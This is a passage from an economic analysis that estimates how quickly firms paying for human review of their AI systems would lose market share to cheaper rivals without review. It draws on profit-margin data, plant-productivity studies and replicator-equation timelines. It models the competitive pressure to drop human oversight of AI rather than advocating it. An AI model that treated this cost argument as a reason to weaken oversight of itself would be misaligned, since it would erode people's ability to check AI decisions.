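| Food wholesalers | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% to 2.7% |
| Grocery and food retail | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| Trucking | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.9% to 7.4% |
| Computer services | 4.5% | 7.4% | 4.7% to 8.0% |
| Business and consumer services | 7.0% | 12.3% | 7.6% to 14% |
| Property and casualty insurance | 11.1% | 15.3% | 13% to 18% |
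| System and application software | 25.5% | 33.0% | 34% to 49% |
| All non-financial companies | 8.6% | 13.1% | 9.4% to 15% |

A 10% cost handicap would wipe out the profit of a typical grocer, trucking company or computer services firm that could not raise its price. In business services, the outcome would depend on how much debt the firm had. A typical insurer would remain profitable. But a grocer spends most of its money on food, so human review of its AI systems' decisions would have to be very expensive to raise total costs by even 2%.

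Software companies spend heavily on review, but they also have the most room to absorb the cost. By the previous section's rough estimate, code review makes a software company's costs 11% higher than those of a rival without it. The 33% operating margin already reflects the cost of whatever review these companies do. If rivals stopped reviewing code and cut their prices by everything they saved, a company that kept its reviewers and had to match those prices would have an operating margin of about 28%.

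Official figures, which include unlisted companies, show a similar gap between retail and manufacturing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026) implies an after-tax margin of 5.9% for large retailers in the first quarter of 2026. The margin rose to 9.6% in the second quarter, but tariff refunds may have inflated it. In Econbrowser's *EJ Antoni* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn warned that manufacturers' profits for that quarter included such refunds, and retailers may have received them too.

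The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2025) implies that manufacturers had an after-tax margin of 12.3% in the third quarter of 2025. Their operating income that quarter was only about 10.5% of sales, according to FRED's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, so the 12.3% includes profit from sources other than making and selling goods, such as investments.

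The largest companies can absorb more added cost than most. *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (Butters, 2026) reports a net margin of 13.4% for companies in that share index in the first quarter of 2026, and 29.1% for those in information technology. Industry averages also include firms that barely break even, and these would fail first if they alone bore the cost of oversight.

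### How long an unprofitable firm can last

A firm can lose money in its accounts for years without running out of cash. Part of its recorded cost is depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years of its use. The firm has already paid for the equipment, and closing would recover only the resale value. As long as revenue covers variable costs and bills such as rent and interest, the firm can keep running until the equipment needs replacing. The owners then have to decide whether to put new money into a business that cannot earn it back.

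A firm can make an operating loss and still take in cash, because depreciation is not a cash expense. In the NYU Stern data, truckers' operating profit was 6.9% of sales, but their profit before depreciation, interest and tax was 15.6%. An extra cost equal to 10% of sales would leave them with an operating loss of about 3% of sales, but they would still take in cash equal to 5.6% of sales before interest and tax. Many could probably keep running until their trucks wore out. Grocers' profit before depreciation, interest and tax was only 5.4% of sales, so the same cost would make them lose cash from the first day. A firm that rents its computing by the hour and owns little equipment also has less protection than truckers, because it must pay for its AI as it uses it.

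Once a firm is losing cash, the time it has left is its reserves divided by its annual loss. With reserves worth 20% of a year's revenue, it lasts ten years if it loses 2% of revenue a year and one year if it loses 20%.

The next table shows how long two firms with reserves of this size would last at different cost disadvantages from oversight. It assumes that neither firm can raise its price or borrow, that sales stay constant and that all costs are paid in cash.

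| Oversight handicap | Original margin of 2% | Original margin of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 years | Still profitable |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 17 years |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 30% | 9 months | 1 year |

A firm with an 8% margin survives for 17 years with a 10% handicap, but for less than two with a 20% handicap. A handicap of up to 8.7% only uses up profit, and anything above that has to be paid from reserves.

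A firm that can raise its price lasts longer. With a 10% handicap and an original margin of 5%, a firm that kept its price fixed would lose $4.50 a year on original revenue of $100 and run out of reserves in a little over four years. If it faced a demand elasticity of 5 and chose its best new price, it would shrink, lose $2.20 a year and last about nine years.

Reserves of 20% are generous by the standards of American manufacturers, which held $992 billion in cash and securities in early 2026, or about 12% of a year's sales, according to FRED. Reserves of that size would last six years at an annual loss of 2% of sales and about seven months at a loss of 20%. A firm may fail sooner, because it needs some of its cash to pay wages and suppliers on time. Owners who see no prospect of recovery may also close the firm early to keep what is left.

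## How fast less productive firms shrink and close

The thresholds above assume that a firm with human oversight competes with rivals that are identical in every other way. But in most industries, some firms need far more labour, equipment and materials than others to make the same product, and economists have studied for decades how quickly the less efficient firms shrink and close. If a 10% disadvantage from oversight has the same effect as any other 10% disadvantage, we can use this research to estimate roughly how fast a firm like Alder, the claims company with reviewers, would decline.

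### The handicap compared with existing gaps

Much of the research concerns American factories, because the Census Bureau regularly asks them what they produce and what they use. Economists combine each plant's labour, equipment, materials and energy into an index of inputs, weighting each input by its share of costs. Output divided by this index is total factor productivity. It covers every input, so it fits the oversight handicap better than output per worker does. If firms pay the same input prices, a 10% handicap lowers total factor productivity by 0.095 log points.

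Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, compared each plant's productivity with the average for its narrow industry in the same year. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from that average, was about 0.37 log points in most of manufacturing and 0.40 in high-tech industries such as semiconductors and medicines. A 10% productivity handicap is about a quarter of one standard deviation. If log productivity follows a bell curve, the handicap would move a plant from the middle of its industry to about the 40th percentile. A randomly chosen plant given the handicap would still be more productive than another random plant in its industry about 43% of the time.

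More recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) show gaps of about the same size. In 2021, averaged across 86 manufacturing industries, the plant at the 75th percentile of total factor productivity was 1.7 times as productive as the plant at the 25th. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is 0.39, and a plant at the 90th percentile is about 2.7 times as productive as one at the 10th. The gap in output per hour is larger, with a ratio of 2.6 between the 75th and 25th percentiles, partly because some plants use more equipment per worker.

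A 10% handicap matters more in industries whose firms are similarly productive. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, the plant at the 75th percentile was 1.3 times as productive as the one at the 25th, so the handicap would move the median plant to about the 32nd percentile. Among drinks manufacturers the ratio was 1.8, and the median plant would drop only to about the 41st. Software and claims handling could resemble either industry, since the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* cover manufacturing up to 2021 and retail up to 2017, but no other services.

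These figures measure output by sales value, adjusted only for industry-wide price changes, so a plant that charges more than its rivals appears more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson also measured output in physical units, such as tons of sugar, for the eleven simple goods in their 2005 study. The standard deviation of productivity was 0.26 log points when they measured output in physical units and 0.22 when they used sales value. The sales-value figure was smaller because efficient plants tended to charge less, which hid part of their advantage. A 10% handicap is more than a third of a standard deviation in these industries.

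### Growth gaps and the selection slope

Decker and colleagues studied about two million plant-years (one plant observed for one year) between 1981 and 2010. They related each plant's productivity to its job growth over the following year, allowing for the plant's size, its parent firm's size, its state, the year and local unemployment. They then calculated how much faster a plant grew if its productivity was one standard deviation above its industry's average rather than at the average.

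The table shows this lead in percentage points a year. The figure in brackets is the selection slope, which is the annual growth a firm loses relative to rivals for each log point of cost disadvantage. Young firms are less than five years old.

| Plants belonging to | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms | 13 (0.33) | 16 (0.40) | 9 (0.23) |
| Mature high-tech firms | 6 (0.15) | 5 (0.13) | 3 (0.075) |
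| Other young firms | 10 (0.27) | 9 (0.24) | 6 (0.16) |
| Other mature firms | 5 (0.135) | 5 (0.135) | 4.5 (0.12) |

In the 1980s and 1990s, a mature firm's plant outside high-tech grew about 5 percentage points faster than average if it was 0.37 log points more productive. Dividing 5 by 0.37 gives 13.5 percentage points of growth for each log point of productivity, or a slope of 0.135. At that slope, a plant with a productivity disadvantage of 0.10 log points, about 10%, would grow about 1.35 percentage points a year more slowly.

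For young high-tech firms in the 1990s, a 16-point lead divided by a gap of 0.40 gives a slope of 0.40, so the same disadvantage puts a firm 4 points a year behind. For mature high-tech firms in the 2000s, a 3-point lead divided by 0.40 gives a slope of 0.075, so it puts a firm three-quarters of a point behind. In every decade and both sectors, efficiency mattered more for young firms. This fits Jovanovic's theory that firms learn how efficient they are by operating. A cheaper rival would be a greater threat to a start-up that paid for human reviewers than to an established company that did.

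Selection also requires efficient firms to expand, as Winter pointed out in his criticism of Friedman. Decker and colleagues checked this by looking at equipment spending. In the 1990s, a young high-tech firm's plant with productivity one standard deviation above average had an investment rate (spending on new equipment as a share of existing equipment) 8 percentage points higher than a plant with average productivity. After 2000, the gap fell to about 3 points. Outside high-tech, the link between productivity and investment strengthened from the 1980s to the 1990s and then held steady.

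### Closure and shrinkage

Job growth in these studies includes plants that close. The researchers divide the change in a plant's jobs by the average of its old and new job counts. A plant that goes from 100 jobs to 90 has a growth rate of −10.5%. Any plant that closes has a growth rate of −200%. For example, a plant that closes with 100 jobs loses all 100, and the average of 100 and zero is 50.

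*Reallocation in the Great Recession* (Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, 2014) separates closure from shrinkage in nearly the same data. It compares a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity with a plant one standard deviation below, so the first is about twice as productive (a gap of 0.72 log points). The more productive plant's job growth was about 11 percentage points a year higher. Its chance of closing was 4 points lower, and if both plants stayed open, it grew 3 points faster. Because each closure counts as job growth of −200%, the 4-point difference in closures accounts for about 8 of the 11 points.

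Their regressions directly give slopes of 0.157 for all plants, 0.138 for plants of mature firms and 0.237 for plants of young firms. The slope for mature firms is almost the same as the 0.135 calculated above, but the two studies share authors and data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Both sets of slopes exaggerate how fast less productive plants lose jobs, because they count a closure as a 200% loss of jobs instead of 100%. Counting it as 100% cuts the gap in annual job losses between less and more productive plants from 11 percentage points to about 7, and the slope for mature firms from 0.138 to about 0.09. For this reason, a forecast based on a slope of 0.135 probably shows market shares shifting too fast, although other problems with the data have the opposite effect.

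The effect on closures looks small compared with the number of plants that close anyway. In an average year, about 70 of every 1,000 plants belonging to mature firms closed. A 10% disadvantage would raise that to about 75. For plants of young firms, it would raise closures from about 150 to 158 per 1,000. Most of the firms that kept human oversight and failed in a given year would have failed even without its cost.

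In recessions before 2007, less efficient plants fell further behind. Where the unemployment rate rose by three percentage points in a year, the gap in job growth between the two plants widened from 11 points to more than 15. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the same rise left the gap at about 12 points. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger suggest that when credit is scarce, a firm's access to loans may matter more than its efficiency. So a firm that keeps costly human oversight of AI might survive several good years and then fail in an ordinary recession.

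### Efficiency and demand

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that demand affected plants' survival more than efficiency did. They measured demand by how much a plant sold compared with other plants charging the same price. This measure had a standard deviation of 1.16 log points, so a plant one standard deviation above average sold about three times as much as an average plant at the same price.

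About 20% of the plants in their study closed within five years. They report that one standard deviation of extra physical productivity reduced the chance of closing by 1.2 percentage points, and one standard deviation of extra demand reduced it by 5 points. The coefficients in their tables imply slightly different figures of about 0.9 and 5.5 points. On either set, a 10% handicap would raise the chance of closing within five years by less than half a percentage point. The annual closure rates in the larger sample imply an increase of about two points over five years if the handicap lasts.

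Demand had the larger effect mainly because it varied much more between plants. Per log point, the effects were closer, at 4.7 percentage points for demand and 3.4 for physical productivity. A plant with a 10% productivity handicap would therefore need only about 7% more demand at the same price to be as likely to survive as before.

### Temporary and lasting disadvantages

At the measured rate of selection, the shift of jobs towards more productive plants should raise an industry's average productivity by about 2% a year. If growth depends linearly on productivity, the yearly gain is the slope times the variance of productivity. With a slope of 0.157 and a standard deviation of 0.36, that is 0.157 × 0.36² = 0.020. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger obtained 2.1 log points from a more detailed calculation that used each plant's actual size and productivity.

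Yet the productivity gaps between plants have not narrowed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the plant at the 75th percentile was 1.6 times as productive as the plant at the 25th percentile in 1987 and 1.7 times as productive in 2021. Inefficient plants shrink and close, but other plants fall behind.

A plant's productivity relative to other plants changes quite quickly. Decker and colleagues estimate that 60% to 70% of a plant's productivity gap in one year remains in the next, although they warn that their data are not ideal for measuring this. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that 31% of a gap in physical productivity remained after five years, equivalent to keeping 79% each year. Differences in demand lasted longer, with 62% remaining after five years, equivalent to keeping 91% each year.

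If 65% of a gap survives each year, a 10% disadvantage falls to about 1% after five years. The direct five-year estimate implies that about 3% would remain. The two studies cover different products, but lasting differences combined with reporting errors would produce this pattern, because an error in one year's accounts usually disappears in the next.

Unlike the usual productivity gap, which fades over time, an oversight handicap would last until the firm dropped its reviewers or found cheaper ways to use them, or until its rivals adopted them too. At a slope of 0.135 and with 65% of the gap surviving each year, a typical 10% disadvantage shrinks a plant by about 4% relative to its rivals before the disadvantage disappears. A permanent 10% disadvantage would shrink the plant by as much in about three years, and would keep shrinking it by 1.35 percentage points a year.

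The slope may also be steeper for lasting disadvantages. Hiring, dismissing staff and closing a site are expensive, so a manager who expects a bad year to pass may wait. Decker and colleagues cite models in which plants respond more to productivity changes that last. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson similarly suggest that one reason demand affects closure so strongly is that differences in demand last. A slope estimated mainly from temporary productivity gaps could therefore be too low for a company that has committed to human oversight.

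### Evidence from sales in four countries

Market share depends on sales rather than jobs. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) examines the sales growth of about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. It excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees and measures productivity as value added (revenue minus the cost of inputs other than labour) per worker.

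In the four countries that Dosi and colleagues studied, productivity accounted for between 14% (United Kingdom) and 19% (France) of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry. Almost all of that came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A firm whose productivity rose by 10% typically sold about 2% more that year, but a firm that was always 10% more productive than its rivals grew hardly any faster. The researchers concluded that market selection is weak in all four countries, and they found no sign that it was stronger in the two with freer markets. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

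If Alder's sales followed this pattern, it would lose about 2% of them in the year it hired its reviewers and almost nothing afterwards. In the previous section's demand model, a high-cost firm also shrinks to a new size and stays there, but the loss is much larger. With a slope of 0.135, Alder would instead lose ground every year.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat closures. In their European data, Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish a firm that had closed from one whose accounts were missing, so their results describe only firms that stayed open. Among American plants that stayed open, Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found a slope of only 0.041, so a plant that was 10% less productive grew about 0.4 percentage points less a year. Most of the difference in job growth between efficient and inefficient American plants came from closures.

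A slope of 0.041 would also explain very little of the variation in sales growth in the European results. Productivity per worker in France had a standard deviation of about 0.5 log points, so a firm one standard deviation above average would grow 2 percentage points faster. The standard deviation of French firms' sales growth was about 20 percentage points. Productivity would therefore explain (2/20)², or 1%, of the variation in growth.

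Even in the stronger American results, productivity accounts for less than 1% of the differences in job growth between plants. The standard deviation of job growth, including closures, was 65 percentage points, and one standard deviation of productivity changed growth by less than 6 points. Productivity is therefore almost useless for predicting what will happen to one company, which may lose a big customer or launch a popular product. Across thousands of overseen firms, such luck would largely average out, and a loss of 1.35 points a year would change the industry.

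Dosi and colleagues also divided each industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts of workers between firms. The shifts contributed 10% of the growth in the median French industry, 9% in the American one, 6% in the British one and −1% in the German one. The pattern was similar in the American data on simple goods, where productivity rose by 5.1% over five years. About 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points of that came from improvements within surviving plants and about 1.35 from plants opening and closing. Shifts between surviving plants made almost no difference.

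These industries became more efficient mainly because existing firms changed how they worked. If firms respond to the cost of oversight in the same way, many will drop oversight before they lose their customers to cheaper rivals.

### Services and the period since 2000

Decker and colleagues repeated their analysis for almost the whole private economy from 1997 to 2013, including shops, software companies and business services. They used about 55 million firm-years and measured productivity as sales per worker. More productive firms again grew faster and closed less often. For mature firms outside high-tech, the slope relating growth to productivity fell from about 0.25 to roughly 0.2 over the period.

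These slopes are not directly comparable with those for factories. If wages are a third of a firm's costs, needing 10% more workers raises its total costs by about 3%, so the slope per log point of cost would be higher than 0.25. But a firm can also have low sales per worker because it does work that its rivals buy from suppliers, which doesn't necessarily raise its costs. The results show that selection occurs outside manufacturing, but they don't give a reliable speed for a given cost disadvantage. They also don't cover Alder's industry, since they leave out finance, insurance and property, where output is hard to measure.

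Selection weakened after 2000 in most of the groups studied. In manufacturing, the lead of efficient plants owned by young high-tech firms fell by almost half between the 1990s and the 2000s. In the wider economy, the equivalent lead for young high-tech firms in 2013 was about two-thirds of its late-1990s level. The 2020 journal version of the study also reports that employment became less responsive to productivity.

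Decker and colleagues concluded that fewer jobs were moving between firms because something had made it harder or less worthwhile for firms to expand and contract, so firms responded more slowly to differences in productivity. They rejected the other explanation they considered, that firms had become more alike and there was less reason for jobs to move, because productivity gaps between firms had widened. They did not test the possible causes they listed, which include employment protection, occupational licensing, land-use rules and weaker competition.

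A slow response in 2013 is weak evidence about competition between firms that use AI. A factory that wants to double its output has to find workers and equipment, whereas Birch, the claims company without reviewers, might need only to rent more computing power. AI could remove the main obstacles to faster selection if those were hiring and building, but it would make less difference if the obstacle was customers' reluctance to switch.

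### From inefficient factories to overseen firms

All these estimates are correlations. Low productivity often accompanies bad management, old equipment or a poor location, any of which can ruin a firm for reasons other than its costs. A company that deliberately pays for reviewers may have none of these problems, so the estimates could overstate its losses. Failing can also cause low productivity, because a plant that is losing customers may keep most of its staff for a while, which reduces its output per worker. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger partly addressed this by allowing for energy use relative to equipment, a sign of how busy a plant is, and their main results held.

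Errors in the data have the opposite effect. A plant that reports its materials wrongly can appear more or less efficient than it is, which weakens the measured link between productivity and growth. If errors made up a third of the variance in measured productivity, the true slope would be one and a half times the estimate, or about 0.20 instead of 0.135. A straight-line estimate can also hide a difference between how firms respond to rises and falls in productivity. Decker and colleagues cite research by Ilut, Kehrig and Schneider showing that businesses respond more strongly to falls. An added cost might therefore reduce a firm's growth more than an equal saving would increase it.

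Job growth is a particularly poor substitute for market share when firms use AI. If Birch doubled the number of claims it settled without hiring anyone, its job growth would be zero. Alder could even gain jobs while losing customers if it hired more reviewers for each claim. The plant figures also give a small workshop the same weight as a large factory, and a firm that closes one plant may serve the same customers from another.

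The slopes are most useful for handicaps about as large as ordinary differences between firms, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. Having people read every line of the rewritten Bun software would have nearly tripled the project's cost. If a whole company's costs rose that much, its disadvantage would be about 1.1 log points, or three standard deviations. On a bell curve, only about one plant in 700 is that far below its industry's average. Multiplying 1.1 by the slope of 0.135 gives a loss of about 15 percentage points of growth a year, but a company with costs that high would probably run out of money long before it lost its customers at that rate.

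## From measured rates to timelines

At the selection slope of 0.135 found for plants of mature American firms, a firm with a 10% handicap from oversight grows about 1.35 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals. We can convert this gap into a number of years with simple algebra.

Imagine a market with many firms like Alder, which employs reviewers, and many like Birch, which does not, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out within each group. If the overseen firms have a share *s* of all sales, their share odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the ratio of their sales to everyone else's. Growth in the whole market raises both groups' sales and leaves this ratio alone. A lasting difference in growth rates shrinks it by the same proportion every year, so its logarithm falls by the same amount every year:

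yearly fall in log odds = selection slope × handicap in log points

The time the overseen firms take to go from a share *s*₀ to a smaller share *s*₁ is therefore

years = [ln(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)) − ln(*s*₁/(1 − *s*₁))] ÷ (slope × handicap)

As the overseen firms' market share falls from half to a tenth, their odds fall from 1 to 1/9 and their log odds fall from 0 to −2.197. With a slope of 0.135 and a handicap of 0.10 log points (about 10%), the log odds fall by 0.0135 a year, so this decline takes 2.197/0.0135, or about 163 years.

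The next table repeats the calculation for other handicaps and for the steepest slope in the American factory data, which is 0.40 for young high-tech firms in the 1990s. None of the studies that measured these slopes includes such a projection. The figures only illustrate what would happen if the measured rates stayed constant throughout the decline.

| Oversight handicap | Years from 50% to 10% of the market, slope 0.135 | Years, slope 0.40 |
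|---|---|---|
| 5% | 326 | 110 |
| 10% | 163 | 55 |
| 20% | 89 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 14 |
| 100% (doubled cost) | 23.5 | 8 |
| 200% (tripled cost) | 15 | 5 |
| 900% (tenfold cost) | 7 | 2.4 |

With a 10% handicap and a slope of 0.135, overseen firms that began with half the market would lose about a third of a percentage point in the first year. They would have 43% of the market after 20 years and 34% after 50. At a slope of 0.40, they would have 31% after 20 years. Falling from 90% to 50% takes as long as falling from 50% to 10%, so overseen firms that began with 90% would need 326 years at the lower slope to fall to 10%.

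The formula can also be used to calculate how much higher overseen firms' costs would have to be for their share to fall by a given amount in a given time. For a fall from 50% to 10% within 20 years, their costs would have to be about 2.3 times their rivals' at a slope of 0.135, or 1.3 times at 0.40. For the same fall within five years, the ratio would have to be about 26 at the lower slope, or 3 at the higher one. Adding a $10 review to each unit would multiply a firm's unit cost by 26 only if its other costs were 40 cents per unit.

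Economists call this kind of calculation the replicator equation, a term borrowed from population biology. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, reviews its use for competing firms. A firm gains market share when its productivity is above the sales-weighted average of all firms, and loses share when it is below. One parameter sets how strongly shares respond to these differences, and Fontanelli suggests it may be low where customers have trouble finding better suppliers or switching to them. If nothing else changes, the most productive firm ends up with the whole market. Modellers usually prevent this by letting weaker firms learn and new firms enter.

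Fontanelli reports that most tests of the equation find little relation between firms' productivity and their growth, although studies of some individual sectors find more. One reason may be that official industry categories are broader than markets. A single category covers both violins and guitars, but a violin maker does not lose customers to a cheaper guitar maker. Many firms also sell several products or export much of what they make, but official statistics count all their sales in one domestic industry. Alder and Birch compete for the same customers, so the slope between them could be steeper than the average slope across an industry.

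### Why a 10% handicap can ruin one firm and barely slow another

The replicator calculation gives a timeline of 163 years for a 10% handicap, which seems to contradict the arithmetic of profit margins. Under that arithmetic, a firm with the same handicap, a 2% margin, fixed prices and modest reserves fails in 2.6 years.

Margin arithmetic assumes a firm that matches its rivals in every way except for one added cost. The slopes come from plants that differ in many ways at once, and the measured differences between them are far too large to be ordinary cost differences. A plant one standard deviation below its industry's average productivity is 0.37 log points behind. If it paid the same as other plants for its inputs, each dollar of its output would cost about 45% more to produce than an average plant's. In the NYU Stern figures, only software companies had operating margins wide enough to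 absorb that. Yet about one plant in six is at least this far behind, and roughly nine in ten plants at that level are still open a year later.

Most of these plants must therefore have something that makes up for their low measured productivity. A plant may pay lower wages than its rivals, or use buildings and machines that it finished paying for long ago. Its measured productivity may also be low because it is having a bad year or filled in the survey wrongly. Loyal customers who pay high prices cannot be the explanation, because the measure already counts a high price as high productivity.

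In the online appendix to *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues describe a model that can represent such advantages. Each firm faces a "wedge", which works like a tax on productive firms and a subsidy to unproductive ones. If the wedge cancels a fraction κ of every difference in productivity, growth responds only to the remaining 1 − κ. If a firm falls 10% behind and receives no matching subsidy, its growth should then fall by 1/(1 − κ) times as much as the measured slope suggests. The oversight handicap is already net of the benefits of oversight, so it brings no subsidy. The 163 years would shrink to 81 if κ were 0.5 and to 33 if κ were 0.8. Both values are guesses, and the slope alone is not enough to determine κ.

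Survey errors have a similar effect. If allowing for them raises the slope to 0.20, the time falls from 163 years to 109. Small errors matter less. When Decker and colleagues simulated errors averaging about 3% in firms' reported employment, the estimated link between productivity and growth changed little.

### Correcting for a cost that lasts

A lasting handicap costs a firm more in total than a gap of the same size that fades, so the firm has more reason to respond to it. How much more depends on two numbers. Persistence, *ρ*, is the fraction of a gap that remains after a year. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar of profit expected next year. A gap that costs $1 this year costs *ρ* dollars next year, *ρ*² the year after, and so on, and its total cost in today's money is

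1 + *δρ* + (*δρ*)² + … = 1/(1 − *δρ*)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent $1 gap costs $10 in total. A temporary gap that starts at $1 costs $2.70 if its persistence is 0.7 and $3.57 if it is 0.8. The permanent gap is therefore 2.8 to 3.7 times as expensive. If firms respond in proportion to the total cost, the slope rises from 0.135 to between 0.38 and 0.50, and overseen firms with a 10% handicap would fall from 50% to 10% of the market in 44 to 58 years.

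A discount factor of 0.9 is reasonable for a business that might close. Decker and colleagues use 0.96 in their model, which has no closures. If a plant also has a 7% chance of closing each year, its owner can expect only 93% of next year's profit, and 0.96 × 0.93 is about 0.89. An owner who ignored the risk of closure and used 0.96 would put more weight on the distant future, so the correction would be six- to eightfold and the decline would take 20 to 28 years.

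European evidence supports the idea that firms respond mainly to changes they expect to last. In *Persistence of Shocks and the Reallocation of Labor*, Roys (2016) studied 28,606 French firms with at least 30 employees between 1994 and 2000. Roys estimated that creating or removing a job cost a firm about two months of a worker's average pay, so a firm has little reason to pay that twice for a change that will soon reverse. Roys also estimated that temporary changes in profitability were larger than permanent ones, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.20.

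Employees absorbed much of the temporary variation. When a French firm's output rose temporarily by 10%, average pay rose by at least 5%, but a permanent 10% rise changed pay by only about 0.4%. Firms may therefore save some money on pay in a bad year, for example through smaller bonuses. Alder could expect little such saving to offset a cost that returned every year.

*Output Fluctuations and Firm Recruitment Effort* (Fontaine, Galenianos and Trapeznikova, 2025) linked Danish firms' output to their online job advertisements. A permanent one-standard-deviation increase in output raised a firm's rate of job advertising by 10% to 16% of a standard deviation. Temporary increases had no significant effect.

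None of these studies tests whether responses grow in exact proportion to the total future cost, and some responses surely do not. Customers who compare today's prices, for example, do not care whether Alder's extra dollar is permanent. If most of the decline comes from customers leaving, the correction should be smaller.

The correction for permanence also overlaps with the correction for survey errors, because such errors make lasting gaps look temporary. Suppose errors make up a third of the variance and 65% of a measured gap remains after a year. About 97.5% of the true gap would then remain, making it nearly permanent. The correction for permanence would be only about 1.2, and multiplying it by the factor of 1.5 for errors would give 1.8. That implies a decline lasting about 88 years, longer than the estimate that ignored errors.

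### Closure below a threshold

In the replicator calculation, every firm that keeps human oversight shrinks a little each year. The cost of oversight might instead leave most of these firms unharmed and ruin those already close to failure. In a model by the economist Hugo Hopenhayn, which Fontanelli also reviews, firms pay a fixed cost to stay in business and their productivity changes from year to year. A firm closes when its productivity falls so low that its expected future profits no longer justify the fixed cost.

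Suppose, as a simple model, that the productivity of firms without oversight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.37 log points, and the least productive 8% close each year. The cutoff for closing is then 1.41 standard deviations, or 0.52 log points, below their average. If oversight lowers productivity by 10%, the whole curve for overseen firms shifts 0.10 log points towards the cutoff. Their average is then only 0.42 log points, or 1.13 standard deviations, above it, and about 13% of them fall below the cutoff.

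In a year, 92 of every 100 firms without oversight survive, compared with about 87 of every 100 overseen firms. If the survivors take over the lost customers in proportion to their own sales, the ratio of the overseen firms' market share to the other firms' share falls by about 5% a year. At that rate, overseen firms go from 50% to 10% of the market in about 41 years. The calculation assumes that firms that close are as large as those that stay open, and that ordinary ups and downs restore the bell curve before the next year. If closing firms are smaller than average, the decline takes longer.

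Larger handicaps eliminate overseen firms much faster in this model than in the replicator calculation, because the bell curve contains more firms near its middle than at its edge. With a 20% handicap, 18% of overseen firms close each year and the decline takes 19 years. With doubled costs, 68% close in the first year and the decline takes about two years.

The results also depend on how similar the firms are. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, whose productivity varies about half as much as in the average industry, a 10% handicap would reduce the overseen firms' share from 50% to 10% in about 18 years. If productivity did not vary, every overseen firm would be equally close to closing, so a handicap would close all of them or none. Margin arithmetic describes this extreme case, which is why its results are so abrupt.

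Real closures depend on measured productivity much less than this model assumes. The model adds about 48 closures a year for every 1,000 overseen firms with a 10% handicap. The estimates by Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger imply about 5 extra closures for every 1,000 plants of mature firms. Temporary productivity gaps and survey errors explain some of the difference, because neither usually causes a firm to close. But firms also close because an owner retires or a main customer leaves, and many inefficient firms keep going. For a 10% handicap, 41 years is therefore probably too short an estimate for a typical factory industry.

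### Shrinking to a new size

In other models, a firm with higher costs loses some customers and then stops shrinking. One is the demand model used earlier to find survival thresholds. Another is Marc Melitz's model, the best-known model of firms in international trade, in which each firm's productivity is fixed and determines its size.

Carlsson, Messina and Nordström Skans (2014), in *Firm-level shocks and labor adjustments*, provide the best evidence for this pattern. They studied 6,137 Swedish manufacturing plants with at least ten employees between 1990 and 2002. Because they had each plant's own prices, they could measure its output in physical terms. To isolate permanent changes in productivity, they assumed that only a change in a plant's technology can alter its physical productivity in the long run.

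A permanent productivity gain of about 10% raised a plant's output by 6% but its employment by only 0.5%, because a more efficient plant needs fewer people for each unit. More than 90% of the eventual change in employment came within a year. If losses mirror gains, a permanent 10% handicap would cut a firm's output by about 6%, most of it probably quite soon, and output would then hold steady. Overseen firms that began with half of a market would still make about 48.5% of the market's output. In the replicator calculation with a slope of 0.135, the loss reaches 6% after about four and a half years and then keeps growing.

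The Swedish results probably understate the damage. To separate permanent from temporary changes, Carlsson and colleagues needed at least five consecutive years of data on each plant, so their sample excludes new plants and those that failed early. They also measured how a plant responded when its own productivity changed and its competitors carried on as before. If half of a market had lower costs and used the profits to cut prices, the other half would lose more than 6%.

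Even with the American slopes, the decline could stop. Decker and colleagues compared plants of the same size, and in their models a firm's growth depends on both its productivity and its current size. A plant that has shrunk to a size that suits its costs need not shrink further. Suppose growth recovers by half a percentage point for every 0.10 log points that a plant shrinks. A 10% handicap would at first reduce growth by 1.35 percentage points, but the plant's size would stabilize after falling by 0.27 log points, or about 24%. Overseen firms would then settle at 43% of the market and never fall to 10%. The half-point is invented, but any positive figure would eventually end the decline.

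The earlier demand model gives a larger loss. With an elasticity of 5 and an original margin of 8%, a firm with a 10% handicap keeps about 65% of its revenue. If all overseen firms were like this and their rivals' sales did not change, their share of the market would fall from 50% to 39%. Their variable cost would have to rise by about 73% for their share to fall to 10%, but a rise of 13.6% would eliminate their profit while they still had 37.5% of the market. In this model, firms with ordinary margins therefore either keep more than a third of the market or fail before they shrink to a tenth of it.

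In these models, overseen firms would shrink each time their handicap grew, so their decline could continue if AI kept getting cheaper while reviewers' pay stayed the same. It would also continue if their rivals reinvested their extra profits in better products.

### Handicaps larger than the observed gaps

The longest timelines apply the slopes to gaps that are common in the data, but the shortest apply them to gaps far outside the data's range. A doubling of costs is a gap of 0.69 log points, or 1.9 standard deviations, and about 3% of plants are that far below their industry's average. A tenfold cost is a gap of 6.2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, fewer than one plant in a billion would be that far below average, so no economist has observed how quickly such plants shrink.

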